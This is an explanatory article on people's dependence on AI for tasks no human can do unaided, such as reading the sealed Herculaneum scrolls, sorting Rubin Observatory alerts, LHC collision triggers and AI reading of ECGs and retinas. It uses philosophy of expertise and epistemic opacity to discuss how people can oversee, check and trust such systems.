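# Human dependence on AI for tasks that people cannot do themselves

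## What does it mean to depend on AI for something no human can do?

Some AI systems do work that no person could do without them, so anyone who wants the result has to rely on the AI. One example is the reading of a scroll from Herculaneum, the Roman town that Vesuvius buried in AD 79. The eruption charred a villa's library, and the surviving scrolls are too fragile to unroll. One lost its outer layers in attempts to unroll it, first in the 1800s and twice more in the twentieth century. In June 2026 the Vesuvius Challenge, a public contest and research project, read what remained of that scroll without opening it. Vesuvius Challenge's *We read an entire scroll* (2026) describes how the team X-rayed the scroll, flattened its layers on a computer, and trained machine-learning models to find ink that is almost indistinguishable from the burnt papyrus. They recovered the lower parts of about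 22 columns of Greek from a treatise on ethics that was probably Stoic.

Capability dependence means relying on an AI for a task that no human could do unaided, so the task goes undone without the AI. Scholars who want to read the scrolls that are still sealed depend on AI in this way.

A task can be done mostly by people and still depend completely on AI, if people cannot do one step in the middle of it. *Complete virtual unwrapping and reading of a rolled Herculaneum papyrus* (Angelotti, Parsons and colleagues, 2026) describes five stages, from building a case for the scroll to interpreting the text, and people did a great deal of the work. Human annotators corrected the computer's tracing of the papyrus surface, and nine papyrologists transcribed the text and cross-checked it. AI models detected the ink. The team trained them on microscopically small regions, never on letters or words,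 partly so that they could not fill a gap with a plausible word.

### Deskilling and dependency

In *How AI Threatens Human Freedom* (March 2025), the ethicist Brian Patrick Green distinguishes dependency on AI from deskilling, the more familiar worry. Deskilling happens when an AI takes over a person's job and the person loses the skill. If the AI instead acquires a skill that no human ever had, nobody loses out and human power grows, but people immediately become dependent on the AI, because without it the job "simply cannot be done". Green thinks the trade is probably worth it in most cases, though the essay's larger argument is that a world full of such dependence would be less free.

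The distinction matters because deskilling has a remedy, at least in principle. In an earlier essay, Green gives the example of airline pilots. Autopilots could handle a whole flight, including takeoff and landing, but airlines and pilots use them for the uneventful middle. Pilots fly the hard parts themselves to stay in practice, so that they can still take over in an emergency. Practice would not help with the scrolls, because papyrologists were never able to see what the AI detects.

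In practice, the two problems can occur together. Suppose an AI sorts ten million documents. A person could have sorted any one of them, but nobody could have sorted them all, so nobody loses that ability. But the people who used to sort a few hundred may stop, and then lose the judgement they would need to notice the AI's mistakes. Green's earlier essay similarly warns that once specialised skills become rare, very few people may be able to tell when the AI is wrong. Green points out that handing the job to another person carries less of this risk, because a human being still knows how to do it and can explain how. With an AI, it may be that no one can know all the steps relevant to whether the result is right, which philosophers call epistemic opacity.

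### Why people cannot do the task

Tasks lie beyond people for at least four reasons.

- Volume: a person could judge each item but not all of them. The scan of a single scroll consists of billions or trillions of voxels (the three-dimensional version of pixels), according to Vesuvius Challenge's *Open Problems* (2026).
- Speed: the answer has to come before a person can react. Green, in *Artificial Intelligence and Ethics*, names cyberattacks and high-frequency trading as areas where human slowness already leaves people out of the loop.
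- Perception: no person sees the signal. Neural networks can tell a patient's sex from a photograph of the retina, and eye doctors cannot.
- Depth: the reasoning is too long or too hard. Green's example is a theorem that a computer proved in 2014, with a proof longer than the whole of Wikipedia was then.

How people can check an AI's work depends on why they cannot do it themselves. They can redo a sample if there is too much of it, or review a decision later if it had to be made too fast. Neither helps much when the limit is perception, because an ophthalmologist can study a retinal photograph all afternoon and still be unable to tell the patient's sex. When the limit is depth of reasoning, a proof that is merely long resembles a problem of volume, since a mathematician can follow any page but not the whole. If the proof is hard, the mathematician may be able to follow every step once it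 is written down, even if they could never have found it.

The retinal case also shows that AI can do a task no human can and still often get it wrong. In 2021, clinicians knew of no distinct difference between male and female retinas. *Predicting sex from retinal fundus photographs using automated deep learning*, published that year, describes a model that clinicians trained to tell them apart, using 84,743 photographs from UK Biobank, a large medical database. The model was right 86.5% of the time on photographs from the same database, but only 78.6% of the time on 252 photographs from a separate eye clinic. At that clinic, its accuracy was 85.4% for healthy eyes and 69.4% for eyes with disease in the fovea, the central spot of the retina.

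### What "no human can" means

The phrase "something no human can do" covers three claims of different strength: that no single person can do the task, that no feasible number of people can, and that no one has managed to do it yet.

The scroll scans illustrate the difference between what one person can do and what many can. A person who spent one second on each voxel, eight hours a day, 250 days a year, would get through 7.2 million voxels a year. (No one reads a scan this way, but it gives a rough measure of size.) A billion voxels would take about 139 years, which is too long for one person, but a staff of 139 could finish in a year. A trillion voxels would take 139,000 people a year, for one scroll out of hundreds. No library would hire that many people, though a government at war might, so whether the task is feasible depends on money and on how badly anyone wants the answer.

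Adding people helps mainly when a task is too much work for one person. If a task is beyond one person because of the speed or perception it requires, it is usually beyond any feasible number of people. Ten thousand traders react no faster than one, and ophthalmologists who are each guessing do no better by voting.

"No one has yet managed to" is the weakest of the three, and it is easy to mistake for something stronger. Before August 2023, a sensible observer might have said that the human eye could not find ink in an unopened Herculaneum scroll. Then Casey Handmer, a contestant in the Vesuvius Challenge, spent hours staring at flattened scans and noticed a faint crackled texture that turned out to be ink. Vesuvius Challenge's *First word discovered in unopened Herculaneum scroll by 21yo computer science student* (2023) credits Handmer as the first person in two thousand years to find ink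 inside an unopened scroll. Luke Farritor, the student in the title, trained a model on the crackle. Each new patch improved the model, and it soon revealed traces that Farritor could not see.

*Virtually Unrolling the Herculaneum Papyri by Diffeomorphic Spiral Fitting* (2025) described the ink as typically not directly visible, even in high-resolution scans, because it absorbs X-rays almost exactly as the carbonised papyrus does. Six months later, Angelotti and colleagues published a finer scan of the scroll in which Farritor had found the first word. People can see the ink directly in that scan, and it matches the text that contestants had recovered with machine learning in 2023. People's earlier inability to see this ink therefore depended on the scan they were using.

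People can now see the ink in that scroll, but shrinking the voxels from 7.91 to 2.4 micrometres also gave them about 36 times as much data to look through for the same piece of papyrus.

People may also be able to learn to tell a person's sex from a retinal photograph. *Factors in Color Fundus Photographs That Can Be Used by Humans* (Dieck, Ibarra and colleagues, 2020) responded to a paper by Yamashita and colleagues on features that people could use to tell male from female retinas. Yet *AI-Assisted identification of sex-specific patterns in diabetic retinopathy using retinal fundus images* (2025) still treats the task as one at which ophthalmologists do no better than chance. Both could be right if doctors fail at the task without training but could learn it. Any statement that no human can do a task should therefore include a date and describe the instruments and training people had at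 the time.

### Degrees of dependence

People can depend a little or a lot on a machine that does a task they cannot do. In *Power-Dependence Relations*, the sociologist Richard Emerson (1962) proposed a rule for dependence between people or groups that also works well for dependence on machines. A depends more on B when A is more invested in goals that B helps A reach, and less when A can more easily reach those goals another way, taking into account what A would have to give up to do so. Emerson left the exact formula open because he thought evidence should determine how the two factors combine.

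Emerson's second factor corresponds to what economists and negotiators call the outside option, which is what a person or institution could still do if the AI were unavailable. In capability dependence, no person can do the same task, so the outside option might be a different AI, another route to the same goal, a poorer result, or going without.

Emerson's rule is about goals, and a goal may be easy to reach even when a particular task is impossible. AI can tell a patient's sex from a retinal photograph and no doctor can, but any doctor can ask the patient, so doctors barely depend on AI to find out. With the scrolls, the alternatives are bad, since opening one by hand destroys it, but the need is not urgent. They have gone unread for almost two thousand years, and no one will be harmed if it takes another ten to read them. A company whose network is under automated attack depends on AI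 far more, because it has poor alternatives and only minutes to act.

An outside option also has to be real. *The AI Resilience Gap* (2026), a framework for firms that build AI into important services, counts a human fallback only if the firm staffs it and the staff can still do the work without the AI and practise often enough to stay able. It calls any other fallback "fictional". Some dependencies can have no fallback, and for those the framework advises firms to plan an exit and, where possible, to make it easy to replace one provider with another. This is sensible, but a firm that can switch providers still depends on AI as much as before, even though it depends less on each provider.

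Emerson also proposed that A's power over B equals B's dependence on A. On that view, as people come to need a result that only an AI can produce, and as their alternatives shrink, whoever can withhold the AI gains power over them, even without exercising that power.

Everyday reliance on a calculator differs from capability dependence because people have a slower method they could use instead. Someone could multiply two fifty-digit numbers with pencil and paper and get the same answer, though the 2,500 small multiplications and the adding up would take an afternoon. People who have forgotten long multiplication are deskilled, but they can relearn it from a school textbook, as can anyone else willing to learn.

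### Control, oversight and accountability

Discussions of AI often run these words together, and a missing human alternative affects each of them differently.

Control is the power to make a system act, or stop acting, for human reasons. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) sets two conditions for "meaningful control": the system's behaviour responds to human reasons, and someone can trace that behaviour to a person who understood it and could influence it. Having no alternative to the system weakens control by making it harder to use. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) observes that an organisation may keep the legal authority and physical access to switch a system off, yet find it harder and harder to do so because nothing else would do the work.

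Oversight means watching an AI's work with the power to correct, refuse or stop it. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026) stress in *Keeping an Eye on AI* that an overseer needs the understanding to recognise when to act as well as the means to act. *Constitutive vs. Corrective* (2026) adds that a person who merely rubber-stamps outputs is not overseeing anything, even if that is their official role. An overseer who could not have done the task has no answer of their own to compare with the AI's, so they may be able to stop it without knowing when they should.

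Accountability is the duty of an identified person or body to explain a result and bear the consequences. An organisation can always name someone, but if no human could have produced the result, that person may not be able to explain it from their own knowledge and may have had no way to prevent an error. Gaube and colleagues warn that making people responsible for preventing harm they cannot prevent creates an illusion of human control. A doctor who signs off on a diagnosis based on a pattern that no doctor can see is in roughly that position.

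## Which tasks are already beyond unaided people?

Astronomers, physicists and doctors already use AI for work they could not do themselves, but what they would lose without it varies widely. AI-written proofs are the main example of reasoning too deep for people. The older examples are tasks that involve too much material for people to work through, happen too fast for them, or depend on things they cannot perceive. Some of these uses have years of results.

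### Volume: the alerts of the Rubin Observatory

The Vera C. Rubin Observatory in Chile repeatedly photographs the southern sky with the largest digital camera in the world. Software compares each new image with a template built from earlier images of the same patch of sky, and subtracts the template to reveal changes, such as a star that has exploded or an asteroid that has moved. Each change triggers a public alert within about two minutes, so that astronomers can point other telescopes at the event before it fades.

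*The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Prompt Processing System* (Findeisen, Lim and colleagues, 2026) gives design figures of up to 10,000 alerts per image and 10 million per night. When Rubin Observatory announced its first public alerts in February 2026, it expected alerts to reach seven million a night, though its *Key numbers* still lists about 10 million.

Suppose a trained person needs ten seconds to decide whether an alert is real. Checking ten million alerts would then take about 27,800 hours, a full eight-hour shift for about 3,500 people every night (or about 2,400 people for seven million alerts). This would be absurd but not impossible, since a large airport employs more people. The staff would also have to work while the telescope does. It takes a new image about every 40 seconds, so at 10,000 alerts per image, 2,500 people would have to be at their screens at all times for about eleven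 hours.

So far, the observatory has produced far fewer alerts. It sent out 800,000 on the first public night, 24 February 2026, which about 280 people could have checked in a shift. Rubin Observatory's *LSST Update 2026-07-17* (2026) reports about 1.4 million detections for a whole week in July, which about 70 people a night could have checked. A repair to the camera's cooling system later kept the telescope closed for eleven nights, so Rubin Observatory's *LSST weekly update (week ending 2026-11-27)* (2026) counts only 23,301 detections, which eight people could have checked in one shift.

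The main long-term limit is the templates. The alert stream cannot run at full scale in 2026 because the observatory is still building them (Cerati 2026, *Precovering Rubin Trans-Neptunian Discoveries in Thirteen Years of DECam Archival Data*). Even after a large expansion in May, Rubin Observatory's *Observations* lists templates for only 1,444 square degrees in the best-covered colour filter, about 3.5% of the whole sky. In the July week, the system processed only 337 of 2,669 images, with about 4,150 detections each. At that rate, a night of a thousand fully processed images would yield about four million detections. Astronomers could therefore still check the 2026 stream by hand with enough effort, but not once templates cover much more of the sky.

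Much of this system is ordinary image processing without AI. Machine learning then separates real changes from false ones and classifies the real ones. The false ones need filtering out because a cosmic ray, or a slight misalignment between the two images being subtracted, can look like a new star. In a draft paper on alert production, Rubin Observatory (2026) warns that false detections may outnumber real ones by ten to one before any filtering. *The Vera C. Rubin Observatory Data Preview 1* (Acero-Cuellar, Acosta and colleagues, 2026) describes a small neural network that gives each detection a reliability score from 0 to 1.

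*The automation of optical transient discovery and classification in Rubin-era time-domain astronomy* (2025) reports that classifiers of this kind are more than 99% accurate. At ten million alerts a night, an error rate of 1% would still mean 100,000 mistakes. Astronomers also have to choose the minimum score an alert needs to be kept. According to *A Bayesian Approach to Prioritizing the Follow-Up of Near-Earth Objects* (2026), keeping only Rubin alerts that score at least 0.9 preserves 95.4% of the detections of known objects and loses the other 4.6%, which are also real.

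The alerts then go to brokers, software platforms that use machine learning to sort them and pass on the interesting ones. Some older software cannot keep up either. *4th TDAMM Workshop White Paper* (2026) puts the limit of one existing system, Kowalski, at about a million alerts a night, so developers have had to write new systems.

People still make decisions at the end of this chain. *GOATS* (2026) describes a trial on two nights in February 2026, when Rubin generated about one million and then two million alerts. Two filters picked out young, changing objects and sent them to astronomers on Slack. The astronomers vetted the list and chose their first target within seven minutes of the alert's timestamp. They could judge these candidates themselves, but they needed the filters to find them among the alerts.

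Earlier sky surveys worked in much the same way on a smaller scale. *Toward decision-aware AI for LSST-scale time-domain astronomy* (2026) notes that people could oversee selected streams when surveys produced between 100,000 and a million alerts a night. At ten million, it describes manual work as infeasible at most stages. Without machine learning, astronomers could fall back on simpler rules, such as looking only at the brightest changes or at a small part of the sky. They could also recruit volunteers, and the observatory already plans to let the public classify some events through the website Zooniverse. Astronomers would still make discoveries but would miss many events that fade quickly.

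Mistakes about objects that do not fade can often be corrected later because the alerts remain available. Cerati, an independent researcher in Italy, searched the 2026 alerts for distant bodies in the Solar System and recovered 1,914 detections of 240 known objects that Rubin's software had not matched to those objects at the time. Failing to follow up on an exploding star is worse, because nobody can go back and observe the first hours of the explosion. AI searches for flaws in software have a similar problem of volume, since there is far more code than people could read.

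### Speed: choosing collisions at the Large Hadron Collider

The Large Hadron Collider, at the CERN laboratory near Geneva, sends bunches of protons around a ring in opposite directions. The bunches can cross inside its main detectors every 25 nanoseconds, or about 40 million times a second. Some of these slots are empty, and *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider* (2025) gives the maximum collision rate as 30 million a second. No experiment can store the data from every crossing, so each has a trigger, a system that selects which crossings to keep.

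CMS, one of the collider's two large general-purpose experiments, makes the choice in two stages. The first, the Level-1 trigger, runs on chips that engineers can configure for a particular calculation. *Evaluation of Novel Fast Machine Learning Algorithms for Knowledge-Distillation-Based Anomaly Detection* (2025) reports that this trigger cuts 40 million crossings a second to 100,000, or about one in 400, with 3.8 microseconds to decide on each. The crossings it keeps go to a large group of computers, where software has a fraction of a second to reconstruct each one in more detail. The software saves a few thousand a second for physicists to study.

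A person needs about a fifth of a second to react to a flash of light, which is about 50,000 times as long as the Level-1 trigger has. Another eight million crossings occur in that fifth of a second.

Adding more people would not help. If each person took one second to judge a crossing, 40 million people could in theory keep up with the flow, but each judgment would take about 260,000 times too long, and the electronics would already have overwritten the data.

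Engineers could extend the deadline only by building a memory large enough to store the data until people could process it. If that memory held every crossing for ten seconds, the time allowed for a Rubin alert, CMS would need 400 million people working at any moment, more than the population of the United States. The speed of the task already puts it out of reach, and its volume would do so even if speed were no longer a problem.

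But none of this requires AI. Physicists wrote most of the Level-1 trigger's rules themselves. One rule, for example, keeps a crossing that produces a muon (a heavier relative of the electron) above a certain energy. Such rules work very well for the signatures physicists have thought of, but they can miss a new kind of particle that leaves some other trace. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* (2026) points out that nobody can recover an event the trigger has rejected.

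CMS has therefore added two machine-learning systems to the Level-1 trigger to look for unusual events. Both were trained on crossings that CMS recorded at random, so they did not need examples of new physics. They are based on autoencoders, neural networks that are trained to compress their input and then rebuild it. An autoencoder rebuilds the kinds of events that were common in its training data more accurately than rare ones, so a poor reconstruction is a sign that an event is unusual.

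The first system, AXOL1TL, works on up to 19 roughly measured objects per crossing, such as muons and jets (sprays of particles). It originally took its score from the compressed form of the event. *Machine learning for trigger, reconstruction and generation* (2026) reports that the fifth version, which CMS introduced in 2025, uses the reconstruction error instead:

$$\text{score} = \sum_i (x_i - x_i')^2$$

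Here $x_i$ is one of the numbers that describe the event, and $x_i'$ is the network's reconstruction of it. The further apart they are, the higher the score and the more unusual the event.

The second system, CICADA, works earlier, before the electronics have identified any particles. It treats the energy deposits in part of the detector as an image of 18 by 14 pixels. A full autoencoder would be too big, so CMS trained a much smaller network to predict the autoencoder's score. According to the *Review of Machine Learning for Real-Time Analysis at the Large Hadron Collider*, CICADA takes about 100 nanoseconds to produce a score, and AXOL1TL takes 50.

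These systems select only a small fraction of what CMS keeps. *Machine Learning on Heterogeneous, Edge, and Quantum Hardware for Particle Physics (ML-HEQUPP)* (2026) reports that CICADA's usual setting allows it about 150 events a second that no other trigger selects, out of the 100,000 a second that pass Level-1. It also describes GELATO, the first such trigger at ATLAS, the collider's other general-purpose experiment. ATLAS deployed GELATO for its 2026 data.

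It is hard to say how well these systems work, because nobody has a sample of undiscovered physics to test them on. Physicists instead test them on simulated particles and examine which real collisions they select. *Model-independent searches and anomaly detection at the CMS experiment* reports that known particles stand out clearly among the events AXOL1TL selects. The rarer, more energetic Z boson stands out more than the lighter J/ψ particle, as it should if the system favours unusual events. This is encouraging but does not establish that AXOL1TL would detect something entirely new.

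CMS could not work without an automatic trigger, but it depends on AI for only a small, and possibly important, part of its search. Without the machine learning, it would still have the rules that physicists wrote, though it would lose some of the events that nobody had thought to look for.

### Perception: weak hearts and retinal photographs

Cardiologists cannot reliably detect a weak heart from an electrocardiogram (ECG) that looks normal. An ECG is a quick, cheap test that records the heart's electrical activity through electrodes on the skin. Cardiologists know some ECG patterns that often accompany a weak heart, but the test does not measure how well the heart pumps. Doctors usually measure that with an echocardiogram, an ultrasound scan that shows the ejection fraction, which is the share of the blood in the heart's main pumping chamber that leaves with each beat. In a healthy heart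 it is more than half.

Attia and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic, a US hospital group, showed in *Screening for cardiac contractile dysfunction using an artificial intelligence-enabled electrocardiogram* (2019) that a neural network could do much better. They trained it on data from 44,959 patients who had had both an ECG and an ultrasound scan. The scans provided the correct answers for training, so no doctor had to see the pattern in the ECGs. When tested on 52,870 other patients, the network identified 86.3% of those with an ejection fraction of 35% or less and correctly ruled out 85.7% of the rest.

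Some of the false alarms may have been early warnings. Among patients whose scans showed no such weakness, those the network had flagged were about four times as likely to develop it later.

Even so, a network this accurate raises many false alarms when the condition is rare. Suppose 20 people in every 1,000 have a heart this weak. The network would flag about 17 of them and about 140 of the other 980, so roughly eight in nine flags would be wrong. A flag is therefore a reason to order an ultrasound scan, which shows whether the person's heart is actually this weak.

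The EAGLE trial tested whether this would help in ordinary clinics. Yao and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 120 primary-care teams either to see the network's results or to work as usual, and followed 22,641 adults with no history of heart failure. Over 90 days, doctors newly diagnosed a low ejection fraction (here, 50% or less) in 2.1% of patients in the AI group and 1.6% in the usual-care group, a difference of five diagnoses per 1,000 patients.

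Doctors often did not act on the network's flags. Among flagged patients, 49.6% had an ultrasound scan when their doctors could see the result, compared with 38.1% when they could not. In both groups, doctors made nearly four new diagnoses for every ten flagged patients scanned, which suggests that the extra scans were about as worthwhile as the ones doctors would have ordered anyway.

EAGLE measured diagnoses, and an earlier diagnosis does not always help the patient. A later trial in Taiwan measured deaths, but it used a different network, which flagged hospital patients at high risk of dying. Lin and colleagues (2024) found that, among 15,965 patients, 3.6% died within 90 days when their doctors received the alerts and 4.3% when their doctors did not. This is good evidence that a warning from an ECG can save lives, but it does not show whether screening for weak hearts does.

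In 2023 the US Food and Drug Administration cleared the company Anumana to sell a version of the technique as an aid for identifying patients who need further examination. As of 2026, doctors still use ultrasound to confirm the result. Where patients can get a scan, they therefore have a good alternative to the AI, which mostly helps doctors decide who needs one. A clinic with an ECG machine but no ultrasound would depend on the AI far more.

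The retinal model described earlier had a predecessor with far more training data. In *Prediction of cardiovascular risk factors from retinal fundus photographs via deep learning*, Poplin and colleagues at Google (2018) trained networks on images from 284,335 patients and tested them on two further groups, of 12,026 and 999. Given one photograph from a man and one from a woman, the network would correctly pick out which was the man's about 97% of the time. Heat maps of the areas that influenced the answer highlighted broad regions, such as the blood vessels and the optic disc (where the nerve leaves the eye), so a doctor learns little from them about what to look for.

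The 97% from Poplin and colleagues is not comparable with the later model's 78.6% on photographs from an outside clinic. The 97% measures how often the model ranked a pair of photographs correctly, which is easier than labelling each one correctly, and the two models were tested on different patients.

Doctors can simply ask a patient's sex, so it would be more useful to predict heart risk from the photographs. Using the image alone, the network could correctly rank patients by their risk of a serious cardiac event about 70% of the time, slightly less often than a standard risk calculator (72%), which uses facts such as age and blood pressure. The best-established use of AI on retinal photographs is to detect eye disease caused by diabetes. Eye doctors can see that disease for themselves, so the benefit of AI is that it saves them time.

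### Hurricanes: a better forecast, with the old one still available

In hurricane forecasting, by contrast, AI is now better than the alternatives, but they are still in use. Physics-based models solve equations on supercomputers to calculate how the atmosphere will change, while AI models learn from records of past weather. Forecasters at the US National Hurricane Center compare the results of both and issue an official forecast.

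The US National Hurricane Center has used AI models since June 2025. AFP's *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (November 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's three-day forecasts are, on average, about as good as earlier models' two-day forecasts. In *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (September 2026), hurricane specialist Michael Lowry compared the DeepMind model with the center's official forecasts. Through 6 September, the model's five-day forecasts of storms' paths were up to 30% better than the center's, and its forecasts of storm strength were about as good.

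Without AI models, the center would still issue hurricane forecasts, but it would lose roughly a day of useful warning. That extra day could matter a great deal to a city deciding whether to evacuate, and people have begun to depend on AI for it.

The fallback also relies on computers rather than unaided people. In 1922 the mathematician Lewis Fry Richardson estimated that calculating the world's weather as fast as it happened would take 64,000 people with pencil and paper. Forecasters handed that work to computers decades ago. They still have a second method besides AI, and staff who use it every day. They also find out within days where a storm went, so they can soon tell if the AI is getting worse. That check isn't possible for discarded collisions, because nobody ever finds out what they would have shown.

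| Case | Why people cannot do it | What people could do without the AI | How soon an error shows |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sorting Rubin's alerts | Volume | Use simpler filters, check a sample, or search a small part of the sky | Often within days if another telescope looks; otherwise perhaps never |
| Picking out unexpected collisions | Speed | Keep only the kinds of event that physicists chose in advance | Never, for a discarded event |
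| Detecting a weak heart from an ECG | Perception | Give the patient an ultrasound scan | As soon as the patient has a scan; perhaps years for a missed case |
| Telling a patient's sex from a retinal photograph | Perception | Ask the patient | At once |
| Forecasting a hurricane's path | They can, with physics-based models, but less accurately | Use those models and lose about a day of warning | Within about five days |

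## How does this differ from trusting an expert or an older machine?

People have always relied on things they could not check. Patients accept diagnoses they could not have made, and pilots fly by altimeters they could not have built, so depending on AI might seem like nothing new. Philosophers had a similar dispute about computer simulation. Frigg and Reiss argued in *The Philosophy of Simulation* that it raised few if any new philosophical problems.

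The objection is partly right, since everyone has to rely on others and doing so is often rational. But a doctor can make the diagnosis that a patient relies on, and an engineer can explain how an altimeter works. When an AI does something that no human can do, there may also be nobody who can explain how it does it.

### Believing what one cannot check

In *Epistemic Dependence* (1985), the philosopher John Hardwig lists things he believed without having the evidence, such as that smoking causes lung cancer. Anyone could look into one such belief, but no one has time to look into them all. Hardwig argues that if a layperson has good reason to think that an expert has good reason to believe something, then the layperson has good reason to believe it too, even if they could not do the expert's research, judge it or understand it. But the layperson's reasons concern the expert and do not strengthen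 the case for the claim itself.

Hardwig argues that thinking for oneself can be irrational, because someone who insisted on checking everything would end up with cruder and less reliable beliefs. A layperson can raise an objection, but only someone with the expert's training can tell whether it is good. The main exception is when the layperson has grounds to suspect the expert of bias or dishonesty.

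Experts depend on one another in the same way. Hardwig's example is a 1983 physics paper with 99 authors. About 50 physicists spent perhaps 50 person-years collecting the data, and the team then searched more than two million photographs and found 47 events of the kind they wanted. Many of the authors would not have known how their colleagues arrived at a given number. Hardwig concludes that either a person can know something without having the evidence for it, or only the team as a whole knows it.

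But Hardwig argues that a chain of people trusting other people has to end with someone who has the evidence. The 99 physicists met this condition as a group, since somebody had examined each batch of photographs.

The Mayo Clinic's ECG network detects weak hearts from ECGs that look normal to cardiologists. The patient trusts the doctor, and the doctor trusts the researchers who tested the network. The researchers know how often it was right, but nobody can say what in a particular patient's ECG points to a weak heart.

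Human experts cannot always explain their judgments either. An experienced nurse may sense that a patient is getting worse without knowing why. *Epistemic Deference to AI* (Lange, 2025) accepts that experts can be opaque, but points out that their colleagues share their way of thinking and can therefore reconstruct some of their reasoning. Cardiologists do not share a way of thinking with the network, so they lack this help in reconstructing its reasoning.

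### Choosing which expert to trust

Hardwig thought laypeople could spot only the more obvious frauds. Goldman is somewhat more hopeful. In *Experts* (2001), he asks how a novice could sensibly choose between two experts who disagree, without becoming an expert, and discusses five kinds of evidence the novice could use.

Experts can judge one another more easily than novices can judge them, because they can compare a colleague's answers with their own. Nobody can come up with an answer to compare with the ECG network's just by reading the ECG, so even cardiologists are in the position of novices when they judge it.

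A novice usually cannot tell whether the premises of an expert's argument are true. They may still notice that one expert rebuts every point while the other has no reply, which is some evidence that the first has greater expertise. Goldman is wary of giving much weight to quick, smooth answers, since skilled debaters and well-coached witnesses can produce them too. A novice gets little of this evidence from AI, because the ECG network gives a score without an argument, and a chatbot can argue just as fluently when it is wrong.

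**Agreement.** It seems natural to side with the majority of experts, but Goldman uses probability theory to show why this can fail. Let $H$ be a claim, and let $X$ and $Y$ stand for two experts each believing it. Their agreement supports the claim to this degree:

$$\frac{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid H)}{P(X \text{ and } Y \mid \text{not } H)} = \frac{P(X \mid H)}{P(X \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(Y \mid X, H)}{P(Y \mid X, \text{not } H)}$$

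The last fraction measures how much evidence the second expert adds. If that expert would agree with the first just as often whether the claim was true or false, the fraction equals 1 and the second opinion adds nothing. For example, a thousand followers who blindly repeat a guru's claim add no evidence beyond the guru's own opinion.

Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and a network that is right nine times in ten classifies it as true. The probability that the claim is true rises to 90%. If a second, equally accurate network gives the same answer, and its errors are independent of the first's, the probability rises to almost 99%. If the second network is a copy of the first, the probability stays at 90%. Networks trained on the same data probably fall somewhere in between, and we cannot tell where from their agreement alone. In *When experts disagree*, Coady disputes Goldman's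 general principle and the formal argument for it, but accepts that it is often a bad idea to go by how many experts hold each view. A copied network fits Goldman's principle about as clearly as any case could, because it always agrees with the original.

Experts earn credentials by showing that they have mastered methods and facts their examiners already know, but no examiner knows how to find a weak heart in a normal-looking ECG. A regulator can check how often a neural network is right at this task and how carefully its makers tested it, and the regulator's approval is only as reliable as those tests.

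**Interests.** Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. Of the studies sponsored by nonprofit organisations, 38% reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with 5% of those sponsored by drug companies. A neural network has no financial interest of its own, but the company selling it does. A novice can still ask who tested the network and who paid for the tests.

Goldman thinks track records may be a novice's best evidence about whether to trust an expert. In 2001 an ordinary person could only guess whether there would be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on 22 April 2130, but anyone there on that day will be able to check by looking. A novice can therefore tell, without learning any astronomy, that someone who keeps making correct predictions of this kind must know something other people do not.

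Judging by past record works as well for a machine as for a person, if people eventually find out the right answer. An ultrasound scan shows whether the ECG network was right, but nobody can check a collision that the Large Hadron Collider's trigger has thrown away. A good record can also mislead if conditions change. The retinal model's record would have misled in this way, because the model did worse at an outside clinic.

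Goldman would also give some credit to students trained by a proven expert, since they probably acquire similar knowledge and methods. Trusting a new version of a network on the basis of the old one's record would be riskier, because nobody can look inside and confirm that it has learned the same thing.

### When no one can follow the steps

Humphreys (2009), in *The philosophical novelty of computer simulation methods*, replied to Frigg and Reiss that computers had made something new possible in science. Philosophers had almost always treated knowledge as something that humans produce, evaluate and use. In a growning number of fields, machines are now a better source of knowledge than people. This creates what Humphreys calls the anthropocentric predicament, the problem of how people can understand and evaluate scientific methods that exceed their own abilities.

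Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to someone at a given time if they do not know, at that time, everything about it that bears on whether the result is right. The process is *essentially* epistemically opaque to them if their nature makes it impossible for them to know "all of the epistemically relevant elements of the process".

The word "all" is important here. Suppose a program carries out 100 million simple steps, which a laptop can do in under a second, and every step matters to the result. A person who took five seconds to check each step, working eight hours a day for 250 days a year, would need about 70 years. They could understand any step they liked, but the process would still be essentially opaque to them because they could not check all the steps in a working life.

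Seventy people could finish the job in a year, so a team can sometimes overcome this kind of opacity. But the fastest supercomputers do more than a billion billion operations a second. At five seconds per operation, everyone alive would need about 85 years to check one second of that work. Another program can do the checking, as with computer-checked proofs, but then people have to rely on that program.

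Even checking every step might not bring understanding. Humphreys quotes the physicist Steven Weinberg, who imagined a computer that could follow every molecule in a glass of water. Its owner would have a "mountain of computer tape" and no obvious way to find the water's temperature or turbulence in it. A cardiologist who worked through every multiplication in the ECG network could be in a similar position.

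People depend on a computer for any work they cannot do themselves in practice, in the time they have. One reply is that they could, in principle, do any computer's work by hand, but Humphreys regards this as a fantasy that ignores how people use computers. A weather model that took a million years to run would be useless for forecasting, even if its equations were perfect.

Humphreys defines opacity relative to a particular person or other thinker. San Pedro, in *Degrees of Epistemic Opacity*, concludes from this that the same process can be more opaque to one person than to another, and can become less opaque as someone learns more about it. When opacity is essential, though, the person's own abilities limit how much it can decrease.

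The philosopher Ramón Alvarado argues that some opacity does not depend on who is trying to understand the system. The number of routes through a computer program suggests how this is possible. A program with 300 independent yes-or-no choices has about 2 × 10⁹⁰ possible routes, far more than there are atoms in the observable universe. Even a mind a trillion times faster than a human's could not test them all.

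This disagreement matters for training cardiologists. If the ECG network is opaque only because of what they currently know, research might teach them to see the pattern it uses, just as a Vesuvius Challenge contestant learned to see ink in the scroll scans. If the opacity lies in the process itself, training will not remove it. Nobody yet knows which is true, and both could be, since cardiologists might learn to see part of the pattern but never the rest.

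### Is a good record enough?

Durán and Formanek (2018), in *Grounds for Trust*, accept that people cannot follow every step of a simulation, but argue that they don't need to. Under their view, computational reliabilism, someone is justified in believing a simulation's result if the simulation is reliable, meaning that it produces trustworthy results most of the time. In an example they borrow, if a reliable espresso machine makes a good cup today, the next cup will probably be good too, whereas a good cup from a bad machine may be luck. Durán has since extended the idea from simulations to algorithms more broadly.

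Durán and Formanek list four sources of evidence that a simulation is reliable, and they apply to the ECG network with varying success.

- Verification and validation: verification checks that a program correctly solves the mathematical model behind it, and validation compares its results with the world. Engineers can verify that the ECG software runs as they intended, but they have no equation for what a weak heart looks like on an ECG. Validation therefore has to do most of the work, by comparing the network's answers with ultrasound scans.
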